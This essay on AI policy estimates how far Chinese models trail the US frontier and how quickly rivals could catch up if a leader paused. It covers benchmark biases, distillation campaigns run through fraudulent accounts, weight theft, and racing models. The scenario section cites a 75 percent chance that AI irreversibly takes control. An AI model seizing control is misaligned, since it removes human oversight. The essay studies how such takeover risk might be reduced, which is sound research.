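Developers can tune their models to well-known public tests, which makes a follower look closer than it is. DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked about two months behind the frontier on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but on a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent.

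A model that is strong in one area can also be mistaken for one that has caught up in general. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot launched in July, beat the best publicly available US models at front-end coding (building what users see on a website). Axios drew a much broader conclusion in its headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps on the simulated corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models. On ExploitBench, it never gained the ability to run its own code on the target in 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. UK AISI and CAISI ran only a few tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability is rough because it rests on ExploitBench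 alone. Kimi K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so its lag is much shorter if a single success is dangerous enough.

A comparison of public models also misses models that the leading firms haven't released publicly. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders. In CAISI's comparison, it scored 57 percent on ExploitBench, well above the next best model, GPT-5.5, at 41 percent. If building the technology counts as a crossing, a follower's distance from the best unreleased model matters more than its distance from the best public one.

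Release dates can also mislead, because developers hold finished models for different lengths of time. A forum post in spring 2026, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, put the gap at under two months, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 slightly outscored Claude Opus 4.6 on one index soon after Opus came out. The two releases were actually about ten weeks apart. But Anthropic reportedly already had Mythos in February, while Moonshot had probably finished K2.6 only a couple of weeks before releasing it. Comparing completion dates instead produced an estimate of about six months in the same discussion, though this depends on guesses about what both companies had and when.

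Because models come out at intervals, a follower rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier leader. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three ways to measure the lag: compare the follower with the leading model that scored just below it, with the one that scored just above it, or with a smooth trend line. The choice can matter a lot. On Epoch's general index, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, between GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released in November 2025). The lag is over eight months from GPT-5 but five months from Gemini 3 Pro. scaling01 prefers the trend line, which at least doesn't depend on a single release.

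Other errors make the lag look too long. The first model to pass a threshold has often been lucky. Benchmarks usually include more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to pass first by luck. *How far behind are open models?* calls this a winner's curse. Testers may also underestimate what a follower's model can do. UK AISI made no special effort to improve the performance of open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 percent without a prompt that Z.ai had written for such tests.

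All of these lags are also for capabilities that followers have already matched. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 4.3 months, but OpenAI first showed that capability in September 2024. Nobody can know the lag for today's best capability until a follower matches it. UK AISI gave the same warning in July about the large jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

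Unreleased models and tuning to public tests seem to be the largest of these biases. Both make the lag look too short, which is a reason to give more weight to CAISI's figures than to the developers' own. A reasonable estimate is that in mid-2026 the best Chinese models were six to eight months behind in general ability and about four to seven months behind in cyber ability.

### A firm's rivals and a country's rivals

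A US firm that pauses alone has much closer rivals than these. The table of scores behind Epoch's open-weight comparison also covers the leading US firms. In mid-April 2026 OpenAI's best model scored 157.7, Google's 156.6, Anthropic's 156.2 and Meta's 155.1. At a growth rate of 14 points a year, Google was about four weeks behind OpenAI, Anthropic about six weeks and Meta a little over two months. A week later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which widened its lead over Google and Anthropic to between two and three months.

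These lags are smaller than the errors in the scores. The confidence interval for OpenAI's best model in mid-April ran from 155 to 165, so Google or Anthropic may have been ahead. Google and OpenAI had also taken the top score from each other three times between early December and early March. The table has no score for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already announced and which might change the order.

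China's lag is the wrong measure for a US firm deciding how long to pause, because another US firm could overtake it within weeks. If the US government can stop all of its firms at once, the relevant lead is the six to eight months over the best Chinese developer, though secret programs on either side could make it longer or shorter. If the danger is that a criminal or terrorist will misuse a model, the developer's nationality matters less than when a capable enough open-weight model becomes available to download.

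### How long other countries took to build the bomb

Nuclear weapons offer a longer record, in which many of the followers have arrived.

| Country | First fission test | Years after the US | First thermonuclear test | Years after the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | – | November 1952 | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4.1 | November 1955 | 3.1 |
| United Kingdom | October 1952 | 7.2 | November 1957 | 5.0 |
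| France | February 1960 | 14.6 | August 1968 | 15.8 |
| China | October 1964 | 19.3 | June 1967 | 14.6 |
| India | May 1974 | 28.8 | Disputed claim, 1998 | – |
| Pakistan | May 1998 | 52.9 | None | – |
| North Korea | October 2006 | 61.2 | Claimed, 2017 | – |

Test dates are also an imperfect measure. Israel is missing from the table because it has never acknowledged a test, although most experts believe it has had nuclear weapons since the 1960s. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them without announcing a test. A list of tests leaves out such countries, just as a list of public releases leaves out unreleased AI models.

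The Soviet thermonuclear lag depends on what counts as a thermonuclear bomb. The table compares first tests of a two-stage design, which can be made almost arbitrarily powerful, and gives a lag of three years. But in August 1953, only nine months after the American two-stage test of 1952, the Soviet Union tested a less powerful bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. An aircraft could carry the Soviet bomb, while the American device weighed more than 70 tons, so the Soviet Union was arguably not behind at all in building a usable weapon.

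A country's lag in building one type of nuclear bomb was also a poor guide to its lag in building the next. France tested a fission bomb more than four years before China, but China tested a thermonuclear bomb 14 months before France. China took less than three years to go from the first to the second, while France took more than eight. Similarly, a rival's lag on today's AI models may do little to predict who will be first to build something much more dangerous.

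American officials disagreed widely about how long the Soviet Union would take to build an atomic bomb. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, told the Secretary of War that a country with good technical and scientific resources could reach the American position in three or four years. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the bomb project, estimated in 1945 that it could take up to twenty, partly because America and Britain controlled the best uranium ore. But the Soviet Union found ore at home and in Eastern Europe, and its spies had supplied the design of the plutonium bomb.

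The official estimates of the late 1940s were less extreme than Groves's but still too late. In July 1949, US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have a bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably by mid-1953. The Soviets tested one on August 29, 1949, ten months before the earliest date and nearly four years before the most probable one. A CIA memorandum repeated both dates on September 20, when American scientists were already analyzing the test's fallout. Outsiders can test a Chinese AI model as soon as it is released, so they are much better informed than the analysts of 1949, but they would not be about a secret government program.

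### From lags to a rival rate

An analyst estimating the rival rate first chooses the threshold, which is the capability whose first construction or use would be dangerous. If nobody has reached it yet, the analyst uses the closest capability that somebody can test and widens the range of possible lags, since rivals may reach the real threshold in a different order. The next step is to list every developer who would keep working during the wait, including any secret programs, and give each a range of lags, corrected for the biases that apply to it. The estimate depends on the earliest arrival, because the wait ends when any one of them crosses the threshold.

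The closest rival is usually less far behind than the average rival. Suppose a leading firm has two close rivals, and each is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to four months behind. On average, each is two months behind, but the closer one is only about 1.3 months behind. A given rival has a 25 percent chance of being within one month of the leader, while the chance that at least one is that close is 44 percent. These figures assume that the errors in the two estimates are independent. If the same flawed benchmark affects both, these differences are smaller.

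Epoch and CAISI measure China's lag by the best Chinese model available at the time, so their figures already describe the closest of many Chinese developers and need no adjustment for the number of rivals. Treating each Chinese firm as a separate rival with the same lag would make the estimated first arrival too early.

A range of lags then gives a rival rate. Suppose the best foreign developer is equally likely to be anywhere from four to nine months behind, and would need exactly that long to reach the threshold. The rival rate is zero for the first four months, then jumps to 20 percent a month. If the rival still hasn't reached the threshold by month six, the rate is 33 percent a month.

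The four safe months at the start depend entirely on the lower end of the range, which the intelligence agencies got wrong in 1949, so it is more prudent to allow for some chance of an earlier arrival. Even a 5 percent chance, spread evenly over those four months, makes the rival rate about 0.15 a year. If the rate stayed at that level, the best wait in the running example would fall from 30 years to about ten months.

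## How long a rival needs to catch up after the leader stops

Anyone planning a pause needs to know the *catch-up time*, which is how long the follower would take to reach the leader's position if the leader stopped now. This equals the raw lag, which describes the past, only if the follower would cover the remaining distance as fast as the leader did. The follower may be slower, because part of its progress comes from *diffusion*, which is what it gains from the leader through publication, copying, hiring or theft. Once the leader stops, there is less and less left to gain this way.

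The raw lag can be a poor forecast of how long a rival needs to catch up, even while the leader keeps advancing. In July 2026 scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the US frontier. But if the Chinese trend continued, Chinese models would reach the general level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced it. The trends of the fastest Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai, implied a gap of just under nine months. The raw lag was shorter because it couldn't include Mythos Preview, which no follower had matched yet. These forecasts also assume that Chinese companies can keep learning from advancing US models, so catching up would take even longer if a US halt slowed them down.

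### Deriving the catch-up time

Gan derives the catch-up time from a simple model of the follower. Let G be the gap in capability. The follower advances at speed a through its own research, and diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month, so its total speed is a + δG. When the leader halts, the gap shrinks at that speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG).

Starting from a gap of G₀, the solution is

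G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ,

which reaches zero after

T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a.

The ratio u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, at the moment the leader stops. Diffusion's share of the follower's progress is then s = u / (1 + u). If u is 4, four-fifths of the follower's progress comes from the leader.

If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, the raw lag is the gap divided by the follower's speed, G₀ / (a + δG₀). The catch-up time is therefore the raw lag multiplied by −ln(1 − s) / s.

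| Share of progress from diffusion | Catch-up time, 4-month raw lag | Catch-up time, 6-month raw lag | Catch-up time, 8-month raw lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 25% | 4.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| 80% | 8.0 | 12.1 | 16.1 |
| 90% | 10.2 | 15.4 | 20.5 |

A follower that is six months behind and gets 80 percent of its progress from diffusion closes 69 percent of the gap in the first six months after the leader stops. Closing the rest takes another six months because diffusion fades as the gap narrows. The follower's speed falls to about 45 percent of its original value after the first six months, and to 20 percent by the time it catches up.

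The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, estimates that the US has a raw lead of four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. Gan runs the formula backward from these estimates to find what share of Chinese progress would have to come from the US. The share is 94 percent if the lead is four months, 80 percent if it is six, and 58 percent if it is eight. It rises as the lead gets shorter because a follower that needs a year to close a smaller gap must be slower on its own.

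This share is inferred from two judgments by a group of forecasters, not measured, and it is sensitive to both. With a six-month lead, reducing the catch-up estimate from twelve months to nine lowers the implied share from 80 to 58 percent. Evidence about how much Chinese companies take from American ones can therefore help check the twelve-month estimate.

### Evidence of copying

The best-documented form of copying is distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. By June, Anthropic's total for four companies had reached at least 44.8 million, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by the American think tank SCSP. Alibaba accounted for 28.8 million of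 these in about six weeks. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. All of these counts come from Anthropic.

In September the NSA, CISA and FBI made a stronger claim in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory. They accused six Chinese companies of making distillation the core of their development strategy, and said it greatly shortened their development times. Some details are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025.

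Chinese documents confirm that distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other records for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to improve an Alibaba model. They warned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. A follower that depended on the leader's breakthroughs would slow down if the leader stopped.

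A rival that relies on distilling the leader's models wouldn't slow down as soon as it lost access to them. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the answer to one expensive query can be reused, so a company that has already collected the answers no longer needs access. Cutting off access is also difficult. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but that buying other users' conversations with the models is much harder to prevent.

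It is uncertain how much distillation has helped the Chinese companies catch up. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with the companies disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered too. SCSP accepts that benchmark scores alone can't separate the companies' own progress from their gains through distillation.

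In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert tries to judge the effect of distillation from the amount of data involved. He estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax could have obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens (word fragments) from the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February. One stage of training Olmo 3, an open model he helped build, used 20 billion, so the data could have noticeably improved the two companies' models. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much. Lambert still doubts that distillation is crucial to these companies, or that anyone could easily express its effect in months of lag.

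Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) instead examines how much computing power (compute) distillation saves. The evidence is patchy because the savings vary greatly between benchmarks and the studies measure different things. Epoch tentatively guesses that a company can come close to the frontier's general abilities with several times less compute, and save more if it only wants a narrow skill. That saving is large, but it probably doesn't make up for the tenfold compute disadvantage that many Chinese companies face. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

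### Evidence that followers can manage alone

Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that losing access to US models wouldn't slow Chinese companies much. He says answers from a stronger model mostly give training a good start. The largest gains come later, when a model is trained on its own attempts at problems with checkable answers, and another model's answers are of little use at that stage. DeepSeek's original R1 paper showed that this training works even without borrowed examples to start from, although less efficiently. Chinese companies could also pay experts to write the examples, as American companies do, but they, like Zyphra, copy from stronger models because it is cheaper.

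A model can also surpass the one it learned from. In April 2026 a White House memorandum said that unauthorized distillation doesn't reproduce the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. Lambert notes that Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model was once ahead of the larger Opus, probably because Anthropic had trained it on Opus's output.

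Chinese companies have also made their own inventions. Epoch mentions DeepSeek's more efficient version of attention (the mechanism by which a model relates the words in a text) and its algorithm for training models by trial and error. But Epoch thinks that most of the important advances have come from companies with a lot of compute, partly because testing new ideas requires so much of it. Prominent American developers have also built products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026). A leader that resumed after a pause could therefore use some of what the follower had published in the meantime.

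Some of the fastest catching up has involved reconstructing a method with little published detail. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies followed OpenAI's o1 with their own reasoning models within months, sometimes using several times less compute. Rivals have more reason to try something once they know it is possible, and they keep that knowledge if the leader pauses. But even a company that knew exactly what to do would have to train the model, which Epoch supposes might take three months.

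For a given raw lag, the more the follower relies on copying the leader, the longer the leader can pause before the follower catches up, a point that participants in the debate may not notice. If the US official is right that distillation is the main reason China is close behind, a US pause is less risky than the raw lag suggests. If Millidge is right, catching up would take little longer than the raw lag. With a diffusion share of 25 percent, for example, a follower six months behind would catch up in about seven months.

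### Checking the estimate against computing power

The leader's advantage can also be estimated from compute, without relying on opinions about distillation. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put America's total compute at ten times China's and estimated that this advantage gives a lead of one to two years. The measured lag is six to eight months. Diffusion could explain much of the difference, and Astral Codex Ten says that most advances in one country quickly spread to the other or are stolen.

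Gan's model allows a rougher but more explicit calculation. In the model, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute does research at 32 percent of the leader's speed at the same level of capability. To keep pace from six months behind, the follower needs about 71 percent of the leader's speed, because the leader had less compute when it was at that level. The follower's own research therefore supplies 45 percent of the speed it needs, and diffusion supplies the other 55 percent. With these numbers, the follower would catch a halted leader in about 8.6 months. If research speed were proportional to compute instead, diffusion would have to supply 80 percent of the speed needed to keep pace.

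In the main scenario, Gan assumes that the follower's own research is only what 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would produce, a figure chosen to match the AI Futures Project's estimate that catching up takes a year. If China has a tenth of America's compute and uses it about as well, it would probably close a six-month lag in less than a year, unless research depends more heavily on compute than Gan assumes.

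If the diffusion share is 55 to 80 percent, a raw lag of six to eight months becomes a catch-up time of about 9 to 16 months. The AI Futures Project's estimate of one year is therefore a reasonable central estimate if the whole United States halts and nobody steals the leading model.

A single US company gets little of this extra time, because its closest rivals have similar compute and do most of their own research. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind, with the same compute as the leader and no diffusion, catches up in 4.4 months because it has more compute than the leader had at the same stage. If Google is four weeks behind a company that halts, it should catch up in about four weeks, or slightly less.

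### Chips, secrecy and theft

A government can lengthen the catch-up time by slowing the follower's own research or by slowing diffusion. When the catch-up time is twice the raw lag, a small cut to the speed of either has about the same effect. With a raw lag of six months, a 10 percent cut to either adds 0.6 months. Larger cuts have unequal effects. In Gan's full simulation, halving the rate of diffusion extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity extends it to 13.3.

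Export controls on chips mainly affect the follower's own research, and their effect depends on enforcement. Astral Codex Ten cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 with no smuggling, but only 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Allowing direct sales of advanced chips would cut that ratio to about two. In November 2026 the US government announced further restrictions.

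Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation could secure a US lead of 12 to 24 months. It describes Chinese companies using smuggled chips and renting restricted ones in Southeast Asian data centers, which the controls didn't cover. Anthropic competes with these companies and doesn't derive the range from a model. The range is at least plausible, since Astral Codex Ten estimates that a tenfold compute advantage would give a lead of nearly the same length.

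Theft can close the gap all at once, whereas the formula treats diffusion as gradual. A rival that stole the leading model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, would have the model itself. The AI Futures Project thinks that US companies are far from secure against foreign governments, so China might obtain superhuman AI right after a US company built it. The project doesn't estimate how likely this is, but even a 2 percent chance of theft each month would mean a 22 percent chance over a year.

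Theft is most dangerous when the leader follows Bostrom's advice to build the system first and pause afterward, because a thief would then get the dangerous system. A leader that pauses earlier has less for a thief to take and can improve its security in the meantime. For this reason, the AI Futures Project thinks that slowing down could leave the US further ahead once AI becomes superhuman. The argument works only if companies use the time to improve security. Some regulation already encourages this, such as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose how they protect their model weights.

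### Why the margin shrinks during a long pause

Suppose both countries stop, and the follower later resumes in secret. The gap in capability hasn't changed, but the follower has more chips than before. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, and research capacity doubles every year. A follower that would have needed 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause needs 8.6 months if it resumes after one year and 5.7 after two. Catch-up time falls faster for a follower that relies entirely on its own research, because growing compute speeds up research but not diffusion. After two years, its catch-up time is 28 percent of the original, compared with 48 percent in the main scenario.

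Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take under 3 × 10^24 two years from now. That is less than the 4 × 10^24 Epoch estimates for DeepSeek's R1, released in early 2025, so a company with the resources DeepSeek had at that time could carry out the training run.

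Reaching the current frontier may take less computing power than outsiders suppose. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent gains in capability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. An analyst who lists only the companies able to pay for the largest training runs may therefore miss some rivals.

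However, a rival also needs compute for experiments. Epoch found that MiniMax and Z.ai used much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Efficiency might also improve more slowly during a pause, since the companies that had stopped were making many of the advances. A sixfold annual improvement is a reasonable assumption if only the leader stops scaling up its models and research continues everywhere else, but it is probably too high if every leading company stops research.

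The rival rate in the equation, μ, therefore keeps rising during a long wait, even if the nearest follower makes no visible progress. The risk from a one-year pause depends mostly on how fast the nearest follower is catching up. Over a pause of five or ten years, companies that can't yet afford the technology may matter just as much.

### What a pause by one country buys

The AI Futures Project gives a worked example of how the US could use its year. In its scenario of an 18-month transition at full speed, there is a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes control. If the government capped each company's risk on the advice of outside assessors, the chance might fall to about 40 percent while the US stayed ahead of China. The group chose these numbers for illustration and is very uncertain about them. They depend on competent assessors, effective enforcement and good use of the extra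 time.

In Gan's two-country simulation, the leader's 12-month pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 29 percent. Gan takes the 75 percent figure from the AI Futures Project's example and sets the productivity of safety research so that a simpler pause with ordinary safety work would reduce the risk to 40 percent, so the result doesn't independently confirm that example. The risk falls further, to 29 percent, mainly because the leader moves its capability-research compute to safety. The simulation also assumes that the knowledge gained keeps its value and that the first country to finish ends the danger from both.

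| What the leader does while the follower races | Chance of catastrophe | From the leader's systems | From the follower's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develops at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| Pauses 12 months, moves research compute to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% |
| Pauses 12 months, uses all compute for customers | 71% | 53% | 18% |
| Gives 5% of compute to capability research and 25% to safety | 41% | 11% | 31% |
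| Keeps its monthly risk under a ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% |
| Uses only older AI models for AI research | 87% | 51% | 36% |

Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. Most of the benefit of pausing comes from the safety work. If the leader uses the 12 months only to serve customers, the risk falls by 9 percentage points, and the follower overtakes the leader. The benefit is also smaller if AI develops more slowly. When the full-speed transition takes 36 months instead of 18, the risk is 87 percent in a race and 49 percent with the best pause, which then starts after about 15 months.

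A leader can also slow down without stopping. It stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, because diffusion disappears once the two are level. In Gan's scenario, the leader can do this by using 0.86 percent of its compute for capability research. If it uses 0.5 percent for capability research and a quarter for safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. These figures assume a very weak follower. If the follower's own research were worth a tenth of the leader's compute, the leader would need to devote about 5 percent to capability research. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals leaves the leader 5 percent for this, after reserving 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety.

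In the last two rows of the table, domestic rules raise the total risk when a follower is racing. Without a rival, the monthly ceiling would lower the leader's own risk from 75 to 65 percent, and the rule about older models would lower it to 68 percent. But both rules slow the leader mostly near the end of the transition, when systems are most dangerous. This gives the follower, which learns about safety at half the leader's normal rate, time to build equally powerful systems before the leader finishes. A fixed limit on research compute spreads the delay more evenly, so the follower spends less time at the most dangerous levels.

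Risk ceilings do badly here because they put the extra time late in the transition, but the AI Futures Project favors them for that reason. It argues that more capable AI can help with safety research by then, and that haste is most dangerous at that stage. It accepts that more time at lower capability levels may be better if rivals can easily steal or distill the leader's models. It also suggests relaxing the ceiling if China speeds up, whereas Gan's leader keeps to the same rule whatever the follower does. Gan doesn't claim that the ranking of policies holds generally, and the ranking depends heavily on closure. If the follower goes on to finish even after the leader succeeds, neither rule makes much difference, and the risk is 99 percent at full speed, 99 percent with the ceiling and 97 percent with the rule about older models.

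## Will rivals stop if the leader stops?

Using a catch-up time to predict when a rival will cross assumes that the rival keeps working while the leader waits. But the rival may stop too and not cross for years, or it may speed up because it sees a chance to take the lead. The rival rate, μ, therefore depends partly on how rivals react to the delay.

In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Hassabis said he thought so. Amodei agreed, but added that an agreement to slow down would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard. Without an enforceable agreement, a company that wants everyone to stop can only stop first and hope that the others follow.

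### What the race models predict

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, all the teams choose their safety levels once and at the same time, so none can respond to another's choice. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster. If everyone knows everyone's skill, the leader can use its advantage to be safer. Suppose the leader's skill is 0.3 higher than the runner-up's, and the runner-up values the leader's success half as much as its own. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.6. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, for a 30 percent chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth just as much to the runner-up, since it means a 60 percent chance of an outcome half as good. If the runner-up saw no value in the leader's success, the leader would have to lower its safety level to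 0.3 to stay ahead.

Knowing more about rivals makes this race more dangerous. In the earlier two-team example, where neither team knew its own skill or its rival's, the chance of disaster was 50 percent at full enmity and zero at half enmity. If both teams know both skill levels, the chance rises to 67 percent at full enmity and 42 percent at half enmity. A team that knows a rival is close behind can't take many safety precautions without risking its lead.

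Information can help if firms can see each other stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop a technology at the same speed, and each decides when to stop for good. While either is still developing it, both risk a disaster that would end all their profits. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

Let α be the rate at which a firm's own development raises its profits, and h the hazard rate of the disaster. A firm whose rival has stopped gains α by continuing and risks h, so it stops too if h is higher than α. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by the time h reaches α, because neither has to fear that the other will go on alone. If one firm stops while h is still below α, the other continues for a while.

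This level of danger is very high because the firm counts only its own lost profits. If a year of development would double a firm's profits, α is about 0.69, and the chance of disaster has to exceed 50 percent a year before the firm follows its rival in stopping. Executives who also cared about their own lives, or anyone else's, would stop at a lower level of danger.

Rivals may also take time to notice a stop. In the meantime, the firm that stopped loses ground and still faces the danger from the other's work. In a version with constant rates, stopping first beats racing forever only if the rate of detection exceeds

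ρα / (h − α + β),

where ρ is the discount rate. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with ρ = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and h = 1. If these are yearly rates, stopping first pays as long as the rival notices within 15 years on average. Even if h is only just above α, five years is soon enough. So when the danger is high enough for a rival to follow at all, fairly slow monitoring will do. The firms may still overshoot, since each would rather stop second, but the expected overshoot is only about as long as the delay in detection.

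Distrust is harder to overcome. Suppose each firm thinks the other may be one that never stops. With the same numbers and an average detection delay of two years, both race until disaster if each gives the other less than about a 9 percent chance of being willing to stop. Between 9 and 17 percent, they may either stop together or race forever. At 50 percent, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most 4 percent. These thresholds are low because the example assumes an extreme danger, about a 63 percent chance of disaster each year.

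Detecting a rival's stop faster doesn't always help firms stop. If each firm gives the other about an 8 percent chance of being willing to stop, the two can stop together when detection takes more than about 2.3 years on average. When it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, each prefers to keep racing until it sees that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Below about seven months, stopping becomes possible again because a firm that stops first can expect a quick response.

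### Pauses that can end

Most real pauses are temporary. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each choose any speed from zero to full at every moment. A safety threshold rises at a fixed share g of full speed, and danger exists only while the most advanced system is above the threshold. Pacing means staying level with the threshold.

The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a summary of the danger the firms would face if both raced from the threshold. Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep pacing, because each does better by racing whatever the other does. Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium, meaning neither firm gains by changing its plan alone, and unconditional racing is not. Between the two cutoffs, both are equilibria. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety progress, with g = 0.9, lowers them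 to 0.1 and 0.2.

One of the paper's examples compares two cases that differ only in the follower's plan. In both, the effective hazard is 0.9, between the cutoffs, and the leader is slightly ahead. If the follower will slow down once it has caught up, the leader slows down and waits for it. If the follower will race whatever happens, the leader does slightly better by racing at once (worth 0.3448) than by slowing down until the follower catches up (worth 0.3396).

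Even in the cooperative case, the follower keeps racing after the leader stops, and slows down only once the two are level. So a leader that sees a rival still working flat out a month into a pause can't conclude that the rival will overtake it. The pause may erase the leader's whole lead without the rival going on to build the dangerous technology, but the leader can't find out until the rival has caught up.

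Secrecy makes pacing harder. If firms can see only each other's released systems, a firm can race in private and build a lead before anyone reacts. When the danger is between the cutoffs, pacing can last only if the delay between building a system and releasing it is short enough. With the profit figures above and a constant hazard, the longest delay that still allows pacing is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay by revealing unreleased capabilities.

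### A partial response

Rivals may also slow down without stopping. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies that each devote a fixed share of their computing power to capability research. If each devotes 50 percent, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk, as in Gan's other papers. If one company cuts its share to 0.06 percent, the share the three would choose together, the others cut theirs only to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. If all three cut their shares to 0.06 percent, the risk would fall to 6 percent.

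Most of that improvement comes from the restrained company's own systems. By Gan's formula, the risk would have fallen to about 61 percent even if the rivals had not reacted, so their response removes only about 4 points. Cutting research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power also delays the rivals' arrival only slightly, from month 18 to about month 20, because extra computing power adds less and less to research speed.

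The rivals hold back so little because each has a lot to lose from a month's delay. A company accepts another month only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Of this, 7.5 points come from competition for a commercial prize that usually goes to an early finisher. Another 0.5 points arise because the company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and 0.25 come from ordinary discounting. If the companies chose a common speed, they would need a reduction of only 0.25 points, since they would all finish together and no company's odds of winning the prize would change.

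Rivals can even speed up when one company slows down. In Gan's model, a small slowdown by one company slows the others only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each company keeps regardless, where N is the number of companies. With three companies the threshold is 3, which is the ratio Gan assumes, so a small slowdown has no effect on rivals. With four the threshold is 8, so at Gan's ratio, if one of four evenly matched companies slowed down slightly, the other three would speed up slightly.

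Gan assumed that racing companies would devote 50 percent to research and chose the strength of competition to produce that figure. The 35 percent response illustrates what strong competition would do and is not an estimate for any actual company.

### Why the models disagree

| Model | What a rival can see | Can a firm resume? | What a rival does when one firm holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Skill, in one version, but not safety choices | Each team chooses only once | Cannot react |
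| *Racing to Ruin* | A stop, at once or after a delay | No | Stops too if the danger is high and it trusts the other firm |
| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | All progress, or only released systems | Yes | Catches up, then slows down or keeps racing |
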